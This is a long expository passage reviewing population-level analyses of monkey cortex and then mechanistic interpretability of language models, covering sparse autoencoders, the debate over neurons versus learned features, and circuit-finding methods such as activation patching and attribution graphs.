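During the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, population activity rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when two reaches went opposite ways. The plane of this rotation captured 28% of the variance on average, and two or three such planes together captured 50–70%. The population's state during preparation determined where each rotation started and how large it was. Fast reaches had larger rotations than slow ones, but the speed of rotation was about the same.

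The reaches were not rhythmic, so Churchland and colleagues had to show how rotations could produce them. They simulated a fast rotation and a slow one and added their outputs. By changing only the size and starting point of each rotation, they could match the activity of a shoulder muscle across all the reaches, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This shows that the brain could build muscle commands from rotations, but it doesn't show that the brain builds them this way.

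Ordinary tuning to movement did not seem to explain the rotations. When the researchers simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, or to a mixture of position, velocity and other features, they found no consistent rotations. But a simpler property of single neurons, the timing of their peak firing, might be enough. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* reports that rotations appear whenever neurons peak one after another in an order that stays the same across conditions, even in arbitrary simulated responses. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* proposes that this order comes from waves of activity that spread across the cortex. On this view the rotations are real but mainly a sign of sequential firing, and researchers still have to explain what produces the sequence.

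The rotations also don't show which part of the nervous system drives them. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in artificial networks trained to control a simulated arm using feedback from it, even when the networks had no connections among their own units. It also reports rotations in two monkeys' somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, and in the movement of the limb. Churchland and colleagues had pointed out that feedback cannot explain roughly the first 150 milliseconds of the neural activity, because the hand has not yet moved. That does not rule out input from other brain areas, and they said the responsible circuitry was unclear. It could lie within motor cortex or in loops that include the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain.

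### A choice between colour and motion

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) used population analysis to study how a brain ignores irrelevant information. They trained two monkeys to watch a cloud of moving red and green dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. A cue indicated which property to report, so the same dots could require different answers. A common theory held that the brain filters out the irrelevant property before it reaches prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in following rules.

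The researchers combined recordings of 388 single neurons with 1,014 recordings that each picked up more than one cell. They made most of the recordings on different days, so the population they analysed was a composite of averages. They kept the first 12 principal components and used the known conditions of each trial to find four directions within them, one each for choice, motion, colour and context. Activity across the population largely separated these variables, although single neurons responded to mixtures of them.

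As the monkey watched the dots, activity moved gradually along the choice direction towards one of the answers. Motion and colour each pushed it sideways, along their own directions. Irrelevant evidence pushed activity only slightly less than relevant evidence did. Strong irrelevant motion pushed activity further along the motion direction than moderate relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. These results were hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence early, although one monkey's colour data were ambiguous. The directions stayed nearly the same in both contexts, which ruled out the idea that the brain selects evidence by turning the choice direction or the motion direction.

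To find a mechanism that could do this, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, whose units feed back to one another, on a similar task. They gave it the correct answers without specifying how to reach them. The trained network reproduced the main features of the monkeys' activity, and the researchers could examine all its weights. They found two line attractors, one for each context, that stored the evidence gathered so far.

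A simplified version with two numbers shows how such a network can ignore an input that still reaches it. Let c be the position along the choice direction and m the position along the motion direction:

dc/dt = km

dm/dt = −m

When m is zero, c stays constant, so the choice direction is a line attractor. Suppose a pulse of motion evidence moves activity from c = 0, m = 0 to c = 0.5, m = 1. As m fades to zero, c changes by k in total. If k is 0.5 when motion is relevant, c ends at 1 and the pulse counts towards the choice. If k is −0.5 when colour is relevant, c returns to 0 and the pulse has no lasting effect. In the trained network, the context signal likewise changed how activity settled back towards the line. Mante and colleagues use the term "selection vector" for the direction that determines how much of an input remains after activity settles. In this example, its weights are 1 on c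 and k on m.

This is a mechanistic explanation of the artificial network, because it specifies the relevant states and how one leads to the next. For the monkeys it is a hypothesis. Unlike the network's sensory signals, the monkeys' faded while the dots were still on the screen. Fixed directions may also miss part of what the brain does. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found an early phase in which evidence accumulated along a line, followed by a phase in which the activity rotated.

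### How the task limits the number of dimensions

A study with a simple task may find few dimensions because the task doesn't require more. The number of experimental conditions also limits how many dimensions a study can find. With 24 conditions, the average activity at a given moment consists of 24 points, which span at most 24 dimensions however many neurons the researchers record. Park and colleagues worry that the difficulty of combining data from different experiments pushes neuroscientists to describe particular brain regions in limited contexts instead of looking for general principles.

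A memory experiment in prefrontal cortex found nearly as many dimensions in the activity of 237 neurons as its design allowed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* compares this experiment with work on artificial networks. Two monkeys saw one of four objects and then one of the other three, and had to remember both objects and their order. They then had to either recognise the sequence or recall it, which gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

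They first removed each neuron's selectivity for one variable, such as the type of test, by adding noise until its average response was the same for both types. They could still decode the type of test from the population. For example, a neuron might fire at 12 spikes per second for object A before a recall test and 8 before a recognition test, and do the reverse for object B. Its average is 10 for either test. But if you can tell from other neurons which object the monkey saw, you can tell the type of test from this neuron's rate.

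Neurons like this one add dimensions because they respond more strongly to a combination than the sum of their responses to its parts. The researchers extrapolated from their recordings to larger populations and estimated about 24 dimensions, the maximum possible. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single variable produced fewer than eight. The extra dimensions let a simple downstream cell separate the 24 conditions in many more ways. They also seemed to matter for behaviour, because their number fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test, even though the researchers could still decode both objects. This is a correlation, so it does not show that losing dimensions caused the mistakes.

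Compressing the data into a few components can also hide what individual cells do. Ba (2025) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that PCA captures broad trends but cannot separate overlapping signals in a single neuron. Ba and colleagues separated dopamine neurons' responses to a stimulus's value from their responses to its salience. They used a type of sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activity as a sum of a few components.

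### Tests with brain-computer interfaces

The best evidence that population structure constrains an animal comes from brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded neural activity into the movement of a cursor. The experimenter chooses which activity patterns move the cursor and in which direction, and can then test whether the animal can produce a particular pattern.

In *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014), two monkeys moved a cursor towards one of eight targets using activity recorded from 85 to 91 electrodes in motor cortex. Each day the researchers identified a ten-dimensional manifold that captured how activity at the electrodes varied together. The monkeys first used an easy mapping from activity to cursor movement. The researchers then switched to a new mapping that required activity patterns either inside or outside the manifold.

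For example, two neurons might always rise and fall together. If the cursor moved right when both fired more, an experimenter could make it move left instead, and the animal would only have to use its existing patterns for different movements. If the experimenter made the cursor move only when one neuron fired more and the other less, the animal would need a pattern it does not normally produce.

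The monkeys regained good control in most of the 42 sessions with a mapping inside the manifold, but usually improved little over several hundred attempts in the 54 sessions with a mapping outside it. Sadtler and colleagues matched the two types of mapping for initial difficulty and for how much each neuron's preferred direction would have to change, so the tuning of single neurons could not easily explain the difference in learning. The monkeys' hands barely moved with either type. The experiment lasted only hours, though, and Sadtler and colleagues thought practice over several days might expand or reorient the manifold. They also noted that the number of dimensions probably depends on what the animal is doing.

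Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar used networks of simulated spiking neurons to study what such learning would require. According to *Learning constrains further learning, neuroscientists find* (2019), they showed mathematically that a network can easily rearrange its existing patterns into new ones within the manifold. This may link the monkeys' difficulty to the connections between neurons, although neither study measured those connections in monkeys.

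Emily Oby and colleagues tested whether paths through the manifold are also hard to change, in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). They challenged monkeys to produce a natural sequence of motor-cortex activity in reverse, while a cursor gave them live feedback on that activity. The monkeys could not reverse the sequence, even after extended practice, although they naturally produced every state in it. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) quotes Aaron Batista, who led the work with Byron Yu, as saying it was "nearly impossible for them". *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025), a comment on the study, concludes more cautiously that the patterns "cannot change rapidly", which leaves open that longer training might change them.

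These experiments partly answer the complaint that manifolds and paths are only convenient summaries, because the summaries predicted which activity a monkey would fail to produce even when it would have helped. But the researchers changed how the activity moved the cursor, not the network itself, so the limits they found could come from connections within motor cortex, from the input it receives, or from the strategies that monkeys try.

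The input u seems to matter in people. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that motor cortex runs by itself once a movement starts, so that u is close to zero. Two people with spinal cord injuries moved a cursor through a brain-computer interface. The researchers varied how strongly the participants' neural activity drove the cursor, so that some movements lasted less than a second on average and others about two seconds.

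Both kinds of movement started from similar neural states. Activity changed quickly at the start of a movement, but then its rate of change fell by about 92%, to near the level between trials. During the long movements, activity stayed nearly steady until the cursor reached the target, in a different state from the one before the movement. If motor cortex were running by itself, similar starting states should have led to similar activity afterwards. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to sustained input from outside the recorded area, but they did not record that input. Controlling a cursor this way is slower and less precise than reaching with an arm, so the result does not show that ordinary reaches need as much outside input.

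Variation between trials offers another way to separate a population's own dynamics from the effects of its input. On each trial, activity strays slightly from its average path. If the population's own connections make activity rotate, these deviations should rotate too, but they need not if the rotation comes from an input that is the same on every trial. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, applied this idea to monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Their results suggested that the rotations there during eye movements came from input from other areas.

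### From population states back to connections

Neuroscientists disagree about whether a description of population states can be an explanation before anyone traces those states to connections between neurons. David Barack and John Krakauer distinguish two positions in *Two views on the cognitive brain* (2021). On the Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, specific neurons and the signals they pass through their connections explain cognition. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, who modelled memories as attractors, the states of a population and how they change explain cognition. Cells and connections implement these changes but are secondary to the explanation on this view.

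Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view for cognition. The selection vector is a good example because it is a property of the whole network rather than of any single unit. A Sherringtonian could reply that Mante and colleagues found it by analysing a network whose every weight they knew, whereas in the monkeys they had only the paths, which several mechanisms might produce. This reply does not show that a full wiring diagram is necessary, but a Hopfieldian explanation still needs evidence that the brain follows the proposed rule of change.

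Low-rank networks show how connections can produce a simple population path. In a rank-two network, the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

Wᵢⱼ = aᵢpⱼ + bᵢqⱼ

Each neuron has four numbers, a and b for how it receives signals and p and q for how it sends them. In a network of 1,000 neurons, these 4,000 numbers determine all one million possible connections. If rⱼ is the firing rate of neuron j, the input to neuron i from the rest of the network is aᵢz₁ + bᵢz₂, where z₁ is the sum of all the pⱼrⱼ and z₂ is the sum of all the qⱼrⱼ. Every neuron therefore receives a mixture of the same two totals, and these totals determine what the network does next, even though individual neurons can respond in very different ways.

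Here the connections are known to cause the low-dimensional path. But modellers can also work backwards, choosing the path and many of the connection values and then solving for the rest. Different sets of connections can therefore produce the same path, as they did in the simulated stomach circuits of crabs and lobsters.

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025), Christopher Langdon and Tatiana Engel tried to infer a small circuit from population activity. Their model has a few nodes, which stand for variables such as context, motion, colour and choice. The nodes excite or inhibit one another, and each recorded neuron's activity is a weighted mixture of the nodes' activity. Langdon and Engel fit the connections and the mixture weights together, so that the model reproduces both the neural activity and the choices. PCA does not include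 these interactions between variables.

Langdon and Engel applied the method to artificial networks trained on a task like the one with coloured dots. In the inferred circuit, the context nodes inhibited the nodes for irrelevant sensory evidence. The circuit also predicted how particular changes to the full network's connections would affect its choices, and when they made those changes, the choices changed as predicted. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good fit, because a wrong circuit could match the recorded activity and still fail the test.

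Langdon and Engel found similar suppression of irrelevant evidence in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing the same task. This appears to conflict with Mante and colleagues, who also saw irrelevant signals weaken but judged the effect too small to explain the monkeys' behaviour. Langdon and Engel's strongest test does not settle the disagreement, because it required changing connections, which they could do only in the artificial networks.

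## Are neurons or sparse features the right units in a language model?

Researchers who study a language model can read and change every connection in it, as Langdon and Engel could in their artificial networks but not in monkeys. They still have to decide which units to describe. The obvious candidate is the neuron in an MLP layer. From about 2023 much of the field switched from neurons to features, which are directions that a second network learns from the model's activations. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

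### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early studies of deep networks found many neurons that responded to something recognisable, but others were harder to interpret. In Inception v1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated meanings.

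The leading explanation was superposition, in which the directions for different concepts overlap. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction and tolerate some interference. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, and most concepts are absent from any given piece of text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that superposition can arise during ordinary training when the useful features are rare in the data. On this account, a neuron looks polysemantic because it contributes to many directions, and the directions are the real units.

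Neuroscientists used a related idea, sparse coding, much earlier. In a sparse code, a few active elements out of a large set represent each image. Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 that sparse coding can explain the responses of simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals (cited in Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*).

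*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is only one possible explanation of it. Bricken and colleagues found another explanation when they tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 in that situation but only ⅓ in the other three, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the correct token always gets a probability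 of ½, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that a new architecture would not produce neurons with a single meaning, and decided to decompose the activations of ordinary models instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites as a sum of a few features from its dictionary, the full set of features it has learned. The SAE has two steps:

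f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first step, the encoder, produces one number for each feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so many features are off. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction, a column of W_d, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. The terms bₑ and b_d are constant offsets. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to reduce

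loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of features. Instead of using a penalty, many newer SAEs keep only a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero.

An example with two units and three features shows the method's power and its weakness. Suppose a model represents French text by the direction (1, 0), cooking by (−0.6, 0.8) and computer code by (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, the offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1.

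| Text | x | Features f | x̂ | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking at strength 5 | (−3, 4) | (0, 5, 0) | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| French and cooking, both at strength 5 | (2, 4) | (2, 2, 0) | (0.8, 1.6) | 7.2 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

In the first row, the SAE recovers the concept exactly, although the model has packed three concepts into two units. In the second row, the SAE turns on the right two features, but at strength 2 instead of 5, because their directions interfere. With thousands of units instead of two, many more concepts can be present before interference gets this bad.

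The penalty also affects which features the SAE learns. Describing a French recipe exactly with the two original features would take strengths of 5 and 5, for a penalty of 1. A single new feature pointing at (2, 4) could describe it exactly with a strength of 4.47, for a penalty of 0.45. If the training text contains many French recipes, training can lower the loss by adding a "French recipe" feature and leaving the other two off. The French feature would then fail to fire on some French text, a failure called absorption, even though the model represents French the same way throughout.

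Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. They deliberately chose a fairly weak algorithm because a stronger one might recover features that the model cannot access. They found many features that were easier to interpret than the neurons. They took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

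### What goes wrong with learned features

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and the part it misses can affect the model's output. Researchers who trace circuits through features often include this remainder as an "error" unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider this unit one of the main drawbacks of learned features because nobody can interpret it.

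The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. In a larger dictionary, one broad feature may split into several narrow ones, and others may have no clear counterpart. Leask and colleagues found this dependence on size and argued that it means the features are not canonical units.

Even two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, changing only the random starting point. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this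 average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing unstable features did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four unstable features were removed for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency.

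Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features were just noise. They compared the subspace that these features span in one run, meaning all the directions that combinations of them can produce, with the subspace in other runs, and found that the subspaces largely matched. In the earlier two-neuron example, the axes A and B can describe the activity of the two neurons, and so can the axes A − B and A + B, because both pairs span the same plane. Similarly, SAEs from different runs seem to find the same region of activation space and divide it up differently.

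This result helps identify which region of activation space a model uses, but it is also a reason not to rely on the label of a single unstable feature. The region's effective number of dimensions is about 60% of the layer's total, compared with about 80% for the stable features, so knowing the region still leaves a great deal undetermined. Population analyses of brains have a similar ambiguity, since a manifold can be reproducible even when the choice of axes within it is arbitrary.

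A readable label is not enough to show that a feature is real. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models, which are open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They asked a language model to explain when each feature fires, then to use that explanation to pick out the tokens it had fired on. For the largest models, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control where each token got a new random starting vector every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

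A random network has learned nothing, so its features cannot reflect learned computation. Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself is sparse and that a random network may largely preserve this structure, which the SAE then recovers. In trained models, but not in random ones, they found that features in later layers depended less on any single token, as one would expect if those features stood for more abstract concepts. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference. SAEs can therefore recover something that training produced, but a high average explanation score doesn't show that they have.

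Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges the assumption behind this approach, that a direction stands for one concept and its strength for how much of that concept is present. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a model towards four tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task when added alone, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. These results show that a direction's effect at one strength doesn't guarantee its effect at another. However, the vectors came from a search for counterexamples, so they don't show how often a model's own directions behave like this. The same caution applies to research on neurons, because a neuron's output is also a direction.

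### The return to neurons

Neurons in most current models are slightly more complicated than those described at the start. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a function that suppresses negative totals, and multiplies the result by the other sum. This product is the neuron's activation, and it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The layer then multiplies the neuron's fixed vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers often treat the two signs, or poles, as separate units because different inputs produce them and they push the stream in opposite directions.

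Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP layer's output, where the last set of weights has already mixed the neurons together. Like the residual stream, this output has no privileged basis. The activations just before that mixing do have one, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

The researchers tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the most influential ones, and set all the others to their average activation. Switching from layer outputs to neuron activations made the necessary circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating influence as well, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons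 were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly. This circuit was about as sparse as those built from SAE features.

This result is about how many units a task needs. It does not show that every neuron has a describable meaning. Subject–verb agreement is also a narrow task, and the test sentences are simple.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked how much learned features add beyond neurons. They studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies were a minority of the features but accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

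The copies were also more reproducible. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. This fits the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that a stable core of features accounts for most of a dictionary's performance, and it suggests that the core might be largely copies of neurons, at least for MLP layers. But the pattern weakened as the dictionary grew. With a million features, only about 2% had a match in another run, and fewer than half of those were copies, so something other than single neurons must make the rest reproducible.

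### Cleaner than they looked

In October 2026 the argument reached a much wider audience through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata argues that the field misread its founding evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. The best-known case is the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

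In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in the same network that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this as an example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the supposed combination, and knows of no second published example. The last layer of Inception v1 contained many neurons that nobody could interpret. But when Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

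On this view, a network with too few neurons learns coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for all cars, rather than combining unrelated concepts in one neuron. A larger network has separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Neurons split as a model grows, much as SAE features split as a dictionary grows, but the division depends on the model's size rather than on a dictionary size chosen by the researcher. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which what a neuron detects expands in small, sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

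Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns against relying on the new estimate, because it depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages and steam engines in general.

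In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide their MLP layers into many blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence came from their strongest activations.

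They then traced what drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped its firings into "modes" with different functions. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. A second model could use them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are still polysemantic.

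In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. If it were described only by its inputs, the neuron would look polysemantic.

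Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still fire for unrelated reasons, and the J-lens could miss contributions that don't correspond to any word. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare.

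### What neurons miss

Learned features still have advantages, most clearly for rare, specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each. The feature responded most strongly to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron almost never did. They also found that learned features were about equally easy to interpret whether they fired strongly or weakly, whereas neurons became harder to interpret once weaker firings were included. In early layers, few transcoder features were copies of neurons.

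Transcoders also reconstructed the layer's output better. But when the researchers kept only the strongest neurons and trained one simple correction to the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with a transcoder. So some of what a transcoder reconstructs seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

MLP neurons also cover only part of a transformer. The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers have to find directions to describe its contents. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, where models need compression much more, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, advocates of neurons and advocates of sparse features are partly describing different places in the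 model, and evidence that neurons are free of superposition is not evidence against SAEs trained on the residual stream.

Critics of the Goodfire work have mostly objected to how far its conclusions reach. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't directly contradict each other, because a neuron can have a good label even if its role in the model's behaviour is unknown. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

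The companion study's figures for sparsity came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Some of the apparent cleanness may also come from the way mixture-of-experts models sort tokens before the tokens reach the neurons. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, which may behave differently.

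The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety researchers care most about unexpected behaviour, and wants the descriptions tested on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A small rise in average loss could hide a large change on a few such inputs. Neurons already do fairly well for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than classifiers trained for the job.

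Neither neurons nor learned features explain a behaviour on their own. Bricken and colleagues called decomposition "just the beginning", and in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team is to find a model's components and then describe how they interact. From a label for the "John" neuron, we learn that the model has a unit that makes "John" more likely, but not how a question about the fourth Gospel activates that unit or what happens when other neurons favour a different name. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, but their labels alone do not show how they produce the answer together.

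## Why do circuits not yet explain what a language model does?

A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one computation, so describing one should show how neurons or features work together, which labelling them individually does not. Researchers have found convincing circuits for some narrow behaviours but have had much less success extending these circuits beyond those behaviours.

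### Finding a circuit

Researchers begin by choosing a behaviour and writing prompts that produce it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses a standard example: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The model should continue with "Mary". Researchers then write a second version with a different answer, for instance by changing the second "John" to "Mary".

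In activation patching, researchers run the model on the first prompt but replace one component's activation with the one it had on the second prompt. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls, that component matters for the behaviour. Patching every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation.

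They keep the components and connections with the largest effects and check whether these are enough. Rai and colleagues use the score

faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E)

Here M is how much higher the full model scores the right answer than the alternative. C is this difference when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the second prompt, and E is the difference when the circuit does too. If M is 4, E is −2 and C is 3.4, faithfulness is 5.4 / 6, or 0.9.

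The best-known early circuit, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, is for the sentence about Mary and John. It consists of 26 attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Each head scores the earlier token positions and copies information mainly from those with the highest scores. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to reduce attention to "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They found heads that pick out the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but their account of how the heads do this worked only partially when they replaced the usual letters with random ones.

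### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and whole MLP layers are large units with many unrelated roles. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that instead traces features, starting from a single prompt. The method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the model's output on that prompt.

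The researchers first build a replacement model, which replaces the MLP neurons with learned features. To do this, they train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original predicted the next token with very high confidence, so the remaining prompts were fairly hard.

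They close this gap on a particular prompt by adding uninterpretable error nodes for whatever the features missed. The outputs then match exactly, but the two models may still compute them differently.

Next the researchers freeze attention, meaning that they record how much each position attended to each other position and treat those amounts as constants. They do the same for the model's normalisation steps, which rescale activations. The direct influence of one feature on another then becomes a simple product:

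influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to a later feature. If the only other contribution is −0.5, the total is 1.5, and the later feature turns on if its threshold is below 1.5.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. They then sort the remaining features by hand into supernodes, which are groups of features with similar roles.

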